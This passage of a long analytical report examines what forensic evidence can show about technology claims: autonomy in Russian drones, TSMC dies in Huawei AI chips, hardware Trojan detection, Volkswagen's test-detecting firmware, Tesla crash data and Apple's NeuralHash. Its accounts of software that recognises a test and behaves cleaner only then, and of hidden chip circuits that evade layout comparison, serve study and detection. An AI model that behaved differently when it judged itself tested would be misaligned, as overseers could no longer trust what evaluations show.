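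The evidence is better for the V2U, another Russian attack drone, because examiners could compare wrecks from different months. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. They carried a Jetson Orin computer and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available program that finds objects in images. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. That seems about right, because a drone with no link can't have a remote pilot, though it could still be flying to a preset point.

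Bondar's most striking example of V2U behaviour is less convincing. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Vehicles and people move, so preset coordinates are a poorer explanation here than at a gas station. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. Witnesses who saw the drones circling could not confirm that they had left their planned route, because they could not see what route Russia had planned.

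Bondar also infers from images and observed behaviour that V2Us may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, which would let them fly as a swarm without radio. The markings might equally help ground crews tell the drones apart.

Some parts of the MS001, a Shahed-136 variant named after a number on board, suggest, though not conclusively, that it had a human operator. Litnarovych, in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, reports Ukrainian military intelligence's analysis of a downed example. It had a Jetson computer, an antenna array designed to resist jamming, and an encoder that converted the camera's analogue signal into high-definition digital video. The encoder may mean that the drone sent live video to an operator, but it may only have prepared the video for the onboard computer.

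The article's full headline says Ukrainian intelligence confirmed "Nvidia AI", but the text says only that the computer is "believed" to enable target recognition and autonomous guidance. It describes the use of AI to change route in response to air defences as unconfirmed. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine reportedly shoots down Russia's new AI-powered Shahed-136 drone* quotes an analyst who compares the same equipment to a self-guiding warhead that works in the final approach. That would be a much narrower kind of autonomy than searching for something to attack.

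The public evidence is thinnest for the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile. In August 2026 Ukraine's defence intelligence service announced that it had found a Jetson Orin computer in one. The service said only that the component "may indicate" the use of AI, as quoted in Levytska's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*. That caution is justified, because the missile might use the computer to recognise targets, to navigate by landmarks, or for something else.

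Missing hardware can be more conclusive. Kronshtadt, the Russian maker of the large Orion drone, promoted AI-assisted operation and progress toward autonomy. According to Bondar, Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found none of the advanced onboard computing that AI processing typically requires. Those drones could hardly have recognised and selected targets by themselves. But much of the AI that Kronshtadt advertised was in the operator's workstation on the ground, so the drones' wreckage cannot confirm or refute it.

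### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known earlier claim of an autonomous attack came with almost no public technical evidence. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described 2020 attacks on the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces. It said the attackers used drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed "to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...".

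The panel gave no source for that sentence, though it cited a confidential one for the next, which is about electronic jamming. Its wider account of the campaign draws on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analysis and social media. The Kargu-2 has a one-page infographic and an entry in a table of embargo violations, which dates its identification to 27 May 2020. Both concern whether Turkey supplied the weapon, which was the panel's main business, rather than how the weapon selected targets.

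The panel also did not write that an autonomous attack had killed anyone, although many headlines suggested it. Rešlová's case study reprints an article from The Verge in which two specialists disagree about the panel's passage. Zak Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the weapons used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, accepted that somebody could use a Kargu-2 autonomously but saw no proof that anyone had. He added that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

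The denials weren't much better supported. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) reported that Turkish military sources confirmed Kargu-2s had flown in Libya but denied that anyone had let them select and hit targets with AI. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported that STM, the manufacturer, denied the drone could strike autonomously at all. But a manufacturer may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down to journalists, and STM had advertised on-board machine-learning algorithms for use against stationary and moving targets, including people.

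*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that an autonomous drone looks just like any other and that even a weapon's internal parts won't always show what it can do. The Kargu-2 has both manual and autonomous modes. Recovered software might have revealed what the autonomous mode could do, but only a record of the flight could have shown which mode the operator had selected.

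Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a newer claim by a Ukrainian drone manufacturer that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers after being sent toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The manufacturer dates this battlefield test to two years earlier, well before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. That doesn't contradict Bondar, who told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. But the public account of the Bakhmut test relies on the manufacturer's word, and the company has a commercial interest in saying that its autonomous drones work well.

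### What encryption or destruction would have hidden

If Russia had encrypted the Molniya's storage, examiners would still have found the camera and the Nvidia computer, and could have noticed the missing antenna. But they could not have read the terrain images or the target-recognition code, which were the main evidence that the drone was not flying to preset coordinates. Their case would have been about as strong as Beskrestnov's inference in July.

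Examiners would have learned even less without recognisable fragments of the computer. Nvidia would have had nothing to identify, and examiners could not have shown that the drone was capable of image recognition. This kind of loss happens with larger weapons. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in a presentation described on the website of the President of Ukraine that every component of the Oreshnik missile Russia fired at Dnipro in November 2024 was lost in the strike.

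Examiners learn most from weapons that failed, and these may not be typical. A drone may have missed its target because its software was faulty or out of date. Now that Ukraine has described what it found, Russia can encrypt the storage in its next drones, so unreadable storage in a later wreck would not show that Russia had given up on autonomy.

Anyone who can read unencrypted files can usually change them too, so a sceptic could claim that Ukraine planted the code. The best answer would be a dated, digitally sealed copy, made soon after recovery, that an outside laboratory could examine. Examiners read such files with much the same methods they use for software in civilian products.

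### A parts database run by one side

Much of the public evidence about these weapons comes from War and Sanctions, a Ukrainian government website. Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention launched the site's database of foreign weapon parts with more than 2,000 entries. Ukrainian defence intelligence now runs the site. DroneXL (2026) counted 5,534 components from 190 weapons there on 2 March 2026, and both totals had risen by August. Visitors can rotate 3D models of the weapons, zoom in on circuit boards and look up each part's manufacturer and country.

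The service openly uses its findings to argue for tighter sanctions, according to Kyiv Post's *Japan, China, Taiwan Tech Is Keeping Russia’s Missile Production Alive*, and thanked volunteers for work that would "directly reduce Russia's capacity to wage war". It has an obvious interest in publicising Western chips and alarming new capabilities. Even if every entry is accurate, it could serve that interest through its choice of which wrecks to publish, which parts to highlight and when to call a weapon "AI-enabled", a label it gives the V2U.

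Outsiders can check some of this material more easily than the rest. ArmyInform's *Foreign technology is killing Ukrainians* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the service showed foreign diplomats components from Russian missiles and drones. Ukraine has also given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). A manufacturer can compare a serial number with its own records, so inventing one is risky. The "AI-enabled" label can't be checked this way, so it deserves less weight than the identification of a chip.

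Bondar identified 705 "AI-relevant" components in Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from companies headquartered in the United States. The total includes processors, but also memory chips and sensors, which almost any modern drone needs. The count therefore measures dependence on foreign electronics much better than it measures autonomy.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia described the Jetson Orin as a consumer product for students, developers and startups, with many "beneficial applications". It told Kramer that it does not sell the computer in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. According to The Insider, Nvidia also said it cannot track where each device goes after that.

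The wreckage is consistent with this. The Jetson in the S-71M had a marking that dated it to March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports to Russia. If the marking is genuine, the computer can't have come from a stockpile that predated those restrictions. The marking doesn't show who sold the computer to the missile's makers. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, while Bondar found that Chinese companies made less than 9% of the AI-relevant ones. The two figures are compatible because components shipped through China can be made by companies from other countries.

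Nvidia can't follow every resale, but if a serial number survives, the company's sales records could still give investigators a first buyer to trace. For a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, the trail may well end at a shop that didn't ask for the customer's name.

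## What does taking a chip apart reveal?

Nvidia recognised its Jetson computer from photographs of a drone's wreckage. An examiner who can't ask the manufacturer, or doesn't trust its answer, has to open the chip. Forgers can cheaply reprint the outside of a chip, but they would need an advanced factory to imitate the billions of transistors inside. A teardown is therefore strong evidence of who made a chip, but weaker evidence of who bought it or whether somebody tampered with the design.

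### From the package to the transistors

The black or metal-topped square on a circuit board is the chip's package, a protective casing with electrical contacts. It holds one or more dies. In an AI processor it also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the main die and feed it data. A laboratory photographs the package, opens it, and removes the layers of the die one at a time, taking pictures as it goes. The upper layers are metal wiring. The transistors underneath are too small for an ordinary microscope, so technicians use an electron microscope. They may also cut through a second specimen to see the layers from the side.

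Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, give their manufacturing processes labels such as "7-nanometre". The label names a generation of technology, and no part of the chip has to measure seven nanometres. To identify the process, a laboratory measures the distances between transistors and between wires, studies their shapes, and compares the results with those for chips from known foundries.

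| Observation | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Printing on the package | Brand, model, approximate date of packaging | Forgers can change it |
| Text or logos on the die | Designer, sometimes the year of the design | The factory may have made the die years after the design |
| Spacing and shape of transistors and wires | Foundry and process | One foundry may have copied another's process |
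| Arrangement of the circuits | Whether two dies share a design | A company may sell one design as several products |
| Memory dies | Memory supplier and generation | The supplier may have sold them to somebody else |

Nvidia sold one chip design as two products, the A100 and the A800. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. According to industry sources cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Nvidia responded by blowing tiny electrical fuses on A100s. This slowed the links enough for Nvidia to sell the chips in China legally, as A800s, for about a year. A laboratory that only matched the layout of the die could not tell the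 two products apart. It would have to examine the fuses, or test the chip before destroying it.

### The phone chip and the AI chip

TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest chip foundry, used to make Huawei's best processors, but since 2020 it has needed an American licence to supply the Chinese technology company. Huawei nevertheless released a smartphone with a 7-nanometre processor, the Kirin 9000S, in August 2023. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart and sells its analyses, clearly attributed that processor to SMIC, China's largest foundry.

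Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* recounts that US officials repeatedly doubted SMIC could make such chips in large numbers. The phone could not settle that question, because one working chip proves that a factory can make it, but not how many defective chips the factory discards for each working one.

Later in 2023 Huawei released a laptop with a 5-nanometre processor, a generation ahead of the phone's. TSMC had made the processor in 2020, and Huawei had stockpiled chips before the restrictions took effect. Someone who knew only the launch date could have mistaken the processor for another Chinese advance.

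TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its AI processor, the Ascend 910B. In October 2024 Bloomberg and other outlets reported TechInsights' finding that the die came from TSMC. Many people had assumed that the 910B, too, came from SMIC.

heise online listed three possible explanations. Huawei might have used old stock, TSMC might still have been making chips for Huawei (directly or through another company), or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more precisely than anyone expected. A copy was a reasonable worry, because SMIC had based its 7-nanometre process on an earlier one of TSMC's. But TechInsights had already told the two foundries apart when it examined the phone, and TSMC has since acknowledged making the die.

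TSMC responded at the time that it "has not supplied to Huawei since mid-September 2020". That could be true even if a new Huawei product contained TSMC silicon, because TSMC could have sold the silicon to another customer. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the United States changed its rules in 2020, and that it "has never launched the 910B chip". Researchers had spotted the chip in servers as early as 2022, and the Chinese internet company Baidu reportedly ordered more than 1,000 in 2023. However, Huawei had never held a launch event for the chip, so its denial may have relied on a narrow meaning of "launched".

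The teardown showed that TSMC had made a die in a Huawei processor, but not when or for whom, so the teardown alone did not refute either company's account.

### How the dies reached Huawei

TSMC could look for the answer in its own order records. TechInsights told TSMC what it had found, and TSMC informed the US government, according to a Reuters report summarised by Quartz. Quartz also cited a Financial Times report that TSMC had told the Commerce Department about a customer ordering a chip that resembled the 910B. At about the same time, TSMC stopped shipping to a client whose chips had ended up with Huawei (Taipei Times, 2025). TSMC wrote in its annual report that it notified the US and Taiwanese governments in October 2024 of a possible diversion to "a restricted entity".

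Two people told Reuters that the client was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. They said the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B, according to The Star's *TSMC could face US$1bil or more fine from US probe, sources say* (2025). Verdict noted that the United States had blacklisted Sophgo that January. In a letter published in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" and said the exports took place in 2023 and 2024.

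If those dates are right, Huawei was not simply using up old stock. But the dates and Sophgo's name come from officials and anonymous sources, and taking the chip apart could not have revealed them. The match between the two chips is probably sound, because a foundry needs the customer's layout to make the chip and can compare it with a die from the market. The match does not show who at Sophgo, Huawei or TSMC knew where the chips were going.

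Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, thought TSMC had enough information to refuse the order. Focus Taiwan reported his argument that the design was plainly for AI, and that TSMC should not have made such a chip for a company based in China because it might be diverted to Huawei. According to heise online, TSMC had manufactured the 910B's predecessor, so the new design must have differed a great deal for TSMC not to recognise it.

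### Two million or three

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Heim estimated that TSMC had made almost 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design, most of which had probably gone to Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the number Huawei received at more than 2.9 million.

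Teardowns could not have produced any of these figures. The figures are compatible, since 2.9 million is more than 2 million, but their agreement is only modest support for their accuracy because nobody has published enough of the underlying data to show whether the estimates are independent.

The number of usable processors is smaller because Huawei's next model, the 910C, combines two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived being combined. If Huawei used all the dies for the 910C and had enough memory, 2 million dies would make about 750,000 working processors, and 2.9 million would make nearly 1.1 million.

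Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputed CSIS's account, arguing that TSMC had made only the die for the original Ascend 910, that SMIC made those for the 910B and 910C, and that the 910C had a single computing die. Anyone with a 910C and a laboratory could easily check most of this. In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained the processor and completed its first analyses. It found dies made by TSMC in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), so Tom's Hardware was wrong about who made the dies in at least those samples.

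TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", as Notebookcheck quoted it. TSMC said it had since halted production and sales. A laboratory can compare the two dies' layouts to check that they have the same design, but it usually can't tell from the layout whether the factory made a die in early 2024 or early 2025. The claim that supply had stopped therefore still depends on TSMC's records.

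The 910C samples also contained older-generation high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies. Identifying the makers does not establish a breach of export rules, because buyers had months to stockpile the memory legally. The American plan to restrict its sale to China leaked in August 2024, and the restrictions took effect that December. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They say Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement, and that its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. They also describe memory reaching China attached to non-working chips. A memory die in an Ascend processor could have come by any of these routes.

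It is harder to say how much of Huawei's output contains TSMC silicon. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reported that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies. Yet Patel and colleagues include SMIC dies in their figures for Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025. These claims can both be right if the examiners opened few processors. If they had opened ten chosen at random and found TSMC dies in all of them, SMIC could still have supplied up to about a quarter of the total, at the 95% confidence level. In practice, examiners take what they can buy instead of choosing at random, and processors from one seller may well come from the same batch.

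### What it cost TSMC

The Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo, and in April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle. Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the forbidden transactions. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at about $500 million, which would make the maximum fine about $1 billion. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC "got fined" that amount, but Reuters' sources had described only a possible penalty.

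The rules for foundries also changed. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that an advanced chip fell under the strictest controls unless the designer was on an approved list or the foundry could show otherwise. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* presents the diversion to Huawei as an example of the gap that this requirement was meant to close.

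A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TSMC could previously determine whether some Chinese designs were exempt by checking their computing power and other features. It can no longer rely on that check for the affected customers, and has told staff to halt those customers' orders for processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtain a licence, according to two people cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC now also looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes.

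The change makes sense after the Sophgo case, because engineers can work out from a chip's design how powerful it will be, but not who will end up with it.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also used shell companies to have TSMC make the chips for its network switches. No published teardown comparable to that of the 910B supports this claim. A laboratory could buy a switch and check whether TSMC made its chips, but evidence of the shell companies would have to come from trade records.

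### Looking for circuits that nobody ordered

A chip from the right foundry may still contain something its designer never drew. A malicious change to a chip's circuits, called a hardware Trojan, might leak information or act as a kill switch. Puschner and colleagues trace the first public discussion of the threat to the US Department of Defense in 2005.

The most direct way to look for a hidden change is to compare the finished chip with the designer's layout file, which specifies the shape and position of everything on the die. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips from different generations of technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). A red team played the attacker, and a blue team had to find the changes without knowing what they were or where to look.

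The red team could not alter the chips, because another company had already manufactured them, so it made small changes to the layout files instead. This works as a test of the comparison, which only has to find mismatches between the file and the chip, whichever was altered. It is less informative about real attacks, since a determined attacker might choose changes that are harder to see.

The blue team prepared the chips mechanically and chemically and took thousands of electron microscope images of the lowest layers, as All About Circuits describes. Those layers contained several hundred thousand standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that engineers assemble into a design. Software then compared the cells in the images with those in the file.

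The team missed some of the changes on the smallest chips. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggested in CASA's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find them. Becker also recommended electron microscopes built for photographing chips, and a clean room to keep dirt off the samples. These remedies are plausible, but the Ascend processors use a 7-nanometre process, much smaller than any the team tested, so good results on older chips would not show that the method works on a modern AI processor.

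False alarms also become a bigger problem as chips grow. If the software wrongly flagged one cell in 10,000, a chip with 300,000 cells would produce about 30 false alarms, which a person could check in an afternoon. A chip with 100 times as many cells would produce about 3,000.

This work is far easier for other researchers to check than most teardowns. The team published its images and the altered layouts as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, and supplies the exact positions of the changes on request. Anyone can therefore look for the changes first, then request the positions to check their results. Taking the images requires an advanced laboratory, but ordinary computers can analyse them, according to the description of the team's talk in CCC's *Unlocking Hardware Security*.

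### Why the design file matters

Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is harmless and that the risk comes from manufacturing and transport. Their method compares the chip with the design file, so a designer can use it to check whether the factory followed the design. But a customer can't use it to find a backdoor that the designer included, because the backdoor would appear in both the file and the chip.

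An outside examiner usually has no layout file, since companies guard them closely. One alternative is to compare several specimens of the same chip, ideally bought in different places. This might reveal that someone intercepted one shipment and swapped its chips for altered ones, but it won't reveal a hidden circuit that every chip contains. To find that, the examiner would have to work out what the circuits do without a layout file, which is an enormous job on a die with billions of transistors.

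Some changes may not show up in a layout comparison. The study's abstract, posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2022), says that the basic techniques are well understood for Trojans that require "evident changes to the silicon layout". An attacker might instead keep a transistor's shape and alter the chemical treatment that determines how it behaves. Research on subtler changes continues. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), for example, is about the standard cells themselves.

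A comparison that finds nothing suspicious is therefore weaker evidence than one that does. An examiner who finds an extra circuit can publish its position, and other laboratories can look for it in their own specimens. If someone alleges a backdoor without releasing a chip, an image or a location, other laboratories have nothing to examine, so the allegation and the manufacturer's denial are equally hard to test.

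### After the chip is gone

TechInsights destroyed the processor it examined, as laboratories generally must to reach the transistors, so nobody can repeat the work on that specimen. Another laboratory could buy a second card, but Huawei's AI hardware is not easy to get outside China, and the second card might contain a different die. A laboratory can reduce the problem by keeping its original images, an untouched specimen from the same purchase, and a record of who handled the parts.

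The public has seen little of TechInsights' evidence. Bloomberg learned of the 910B teardown from people who asked not to be named because the report wasn't public. TechInsights declined to comment, and it released its 910C analyses to subscribers. Its findings are still credible, largely because TSMC confirmed the central one against its own interest, but a reader without a subscription has no images to check them against. If TSMC had denied making the die, outsiders would have had to choose between two companies' accounts or pay for another teardown.

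Even perfect images of a chip show almost nothing about how its owner used it. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the circuits look the same whatever model ran on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, said it trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until the United States blocked their export in October 2023. Opening one of DeepSeek's processors might show that it was an H800, but not whether DeepSeek also had banned H100s or which chips trained V3. The analyst Ben Thompson found better evidence in DeepSeek's software methods, many of which suit chips that, like the H800, have slow links between them. CSIS considers this strong support for the claim that DeepSeek used H800s, but not proof that it used nothing else.

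## What can be learned when the examiner holds the software itself?

To find out what a product does, and not just what it is made of, an examiner usually needs its software. Outsiders have obtained software from a carmaker's repair website, a wrecked car's computer and ordinary phones, and used it to test the companies' claims.

### Volkswagen on the road

Before a new car goes on sale, regulators measure its exhaust in a laboratory. The car stands on a dynamometer, which lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and a driver follows a set schedule of speeds. The schedule is public, which makes the test fair and repeatable but also means that every carmaker knows exactly what a test looks like.

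Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of common air pollutants, and another 5 to 20 times. The same two cars had emitted about half the limit or less on a dynamometer at the California regulator's laboratory. The report did not name the makes, but the university later identified both as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

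The team had already addressed the ordinary explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. Their engines were already warm on the road, which normally means lower emissions than in the laboratory test, which starts with a cold engine. The remaining car used the same kind of exhaust treatment as one of the Volkswagens and met the limit everywhere except on a hilly rural route, so the technology could evidently work outside a laboratory.

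The measurements couldn't show why the Volkswagens were so much dirtier on the road. On a long trip between California and Washington State, one of them averaged six times the limit, yet met it on flat stretches with the cruise control on. Volkswagen could still have blamed hills, traffic or a badly tuned engine. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

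### How the software recognised a test

The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating in September 2015, and the company had admitted it by the time Contag, Li and colleagues published their analysis of the engine software in 2017. Their paper, *How They Did It*, explained how the cheating worked and measured how widely the code had spread.

The code was in the firmware, the built-in software of the computer that controls the engine. When the engine started at ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the firmware treated the drive as a possible test. It then tracked the distance travelled over time and compared it with up to seven stored profiles. Each profile had an upper and a lower curve, and several closely matched official test schedules. Once the car had gone outside every profile, the firmware classified the drive as ordinary and switched to dirtier settings.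 Mistaking ordinary driving for a test mattered little to Volkswagen, since the car would just run clean for a while.

Bosch, which made the engine computer, called this logic an "acoustic condition" in its documents. In December 2014, after California's regulator had begun to investigate, a firmware update for the Volkswagen Passat added a check of the steering wheel's angle, which is hard to explain as noise control.

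Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched firmware for pairs of curves used in this way. They ran it on 926 firmware images (complete copies of the software for an engine computer), and it flagged 406 as containing a potential defeat device, the legal term for a mechanism that weakens pollution controls in normal driving. Some of these contained the code but didn't use it. At least one test profile was active in 333, according to a summary of the research in jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017). Contag and colleagues also checked for one possible effect, a change to the system that lowers nitrogen oxides by feeding exhaust gas back into the engine. The code could alter that system in at least 268 images, and the stored settings confirmed that it did so in 247.

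The researchers collected whatever images they could find, often including several versions for one model, so the 406 flagged images don't show that 44% of these cars cheated. Cars running the other 520 may also have cheated, because the program looked for only one method of recognising a test and a manufacturer could have used another.

In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler said its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run their emission controls only during one. Contag and colleagues found a timer in the Fiat 500X, though no stored test profiles. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the engine cleaned out its nitrogen oxide trap less often, which saves fuel but lets more pollution through. The European laboratory test takes about 20 minutes, so it ends before this change. The engineering documents label one set of rules for cleaning the trap "homologation", meaning official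 approval, and the other "real driving".

The labels make an innocent purpose very hard to believe, though Fiat Chrysler's statement might still be literally true, since a timer doesn't detect anything and the cleaner settings also apply to every short trip. Such logic isn't necessarily illegal, because the US definition of a defeat device makes exceptions, for instance for protecting the vehicle from damage. Felix Domke, one of the researchers, went on to examine dozens of engine computers. Domke and Burger write in *10 years of Dieselgate* that the suspicious logic Domke found was "more often than not" a defeat device in a court's view.

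Much of the Volkswagen firmware came from the company's own portal for repair shops, but Contag and colleagues could not be certain that the Bosch documents or the Fiat firmware were authentic. The documents came from websites where car enthusiasts trade them, and the Fiat firmware came from a seller who described it as unmodified. The researchers checked that key parts of the Volkswagen documents matched the code, and noted that their Fiat findings agreed with the German regulator's own tests.

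The researchers also found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code for both companies. According to UC San Diego, where some of them worked, the carmakers then enabled the code by entering particular values. An examiner can tell from the firmware that somebody entered those values, but not who approved them.

### The data Tesla could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He looked away to pick up a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

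After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its camera and sensor data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla over a crash and asked for its snapshot. Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

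In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' specialist, a hacker known online as greentheonly, strongly objected because starting the computer could set off updates that overwrote the evidence. Greentheonly instead worked from a forensic copy, a duplicate of everything stored in the computer, and within minutes found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

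The plaintiffs had no access to Tesla's servers, but a record in the car showed that the company's statement about them was false. Tesla conceded that it had had the data all along. It said that its staff had searched under the two identifiers that normally lead to a snapshot and found nothing, which at worst was negligent. An Autopilot engineer's testimony suggested that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. That could explain why the search failed, but not why anyone deleted the copy. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately failed to produce the data, but ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

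The data did not settle who was to blame for the crash. A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 miles per hour is roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and called the recording "amazingly helpful" to its case. Both arguments can be partly right, since a driver watching the road may notice a parked SUV long before the software does.

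In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owes $243 million, about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also wants the verdict thrown out, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

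Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data, and that the same method would fail on a car that crashed today.

### NeuralHash and the version nobody saw

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, against a list of known child abuse images. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code, and the phone would compare that code with the codes of the listed images. A resized or recompressed copy of a picture was supposed to get the same code as the original, and Apple stated in its technical summary that only a nearly identical image could do so.

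Apple had already shipped a version of NeuralHash inside the iPhone's operating system. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted it and converted it to run on ordinary computers. Others soon produced a collision, meaning two plainly different images with the same code. For the version on the phones, that single collision refuted the statement that only nearly identical images share a code.

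Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one. It added that it would review an account only after about 30 matches, and that a second, separate check on its servers would catch false matches. The collision didn't test Apple's best-known figure, a chance of less than one in a trillion per year of wrongly flagging a given account, because that figure depended on the whole system, and outsiders did not have most of it.

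Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and abandoned the plan in December 2022. The final version never reached anyone's phone, so nobody outside the company could test Apple's answer, which may have been true.

### What the companies could still dispute

| Company | What the examiners held | What they refuted | What the company could still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Firmware and engineering documents | That hills, traffic or poor tuning explained the dirty cars | Who had approved the cheating |
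| Fiat Chrysler | One firmware file and its documentation | That the car treated a test-length drive like any other | Whether a timer "detects" a test, and whether the file was original |
| Tesla | The crashed car's computer | That the snapshot had never reached Tesla | Whether it withheld the data on purpose, and whether Autopilot was to blame |
| Apple | The version of NeuralHash on its phones | That only nearly identical images share a code | Whether the final system had the same weakness |

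None of these companies could easily dispute what the recovered software or data contained. The remaining questions were mostly about intent, legal meaning, or versions the examiner didn't have. Apple's defence is the most relevant to AI developers, who replace their models every few months and can nearly always say that an outsider tested an old one.

### What downloadable weights reveal

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up part of that defence, because anyone can show exactly which files they tested. An examiner can compute a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. NeuralHash, by contrast, was meant to ignore small changes. If two laboratories get the same hash, they have the same model. With a downloaded copy, the regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case would not have needed a stand-in, provided the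 firm had been running the published version.

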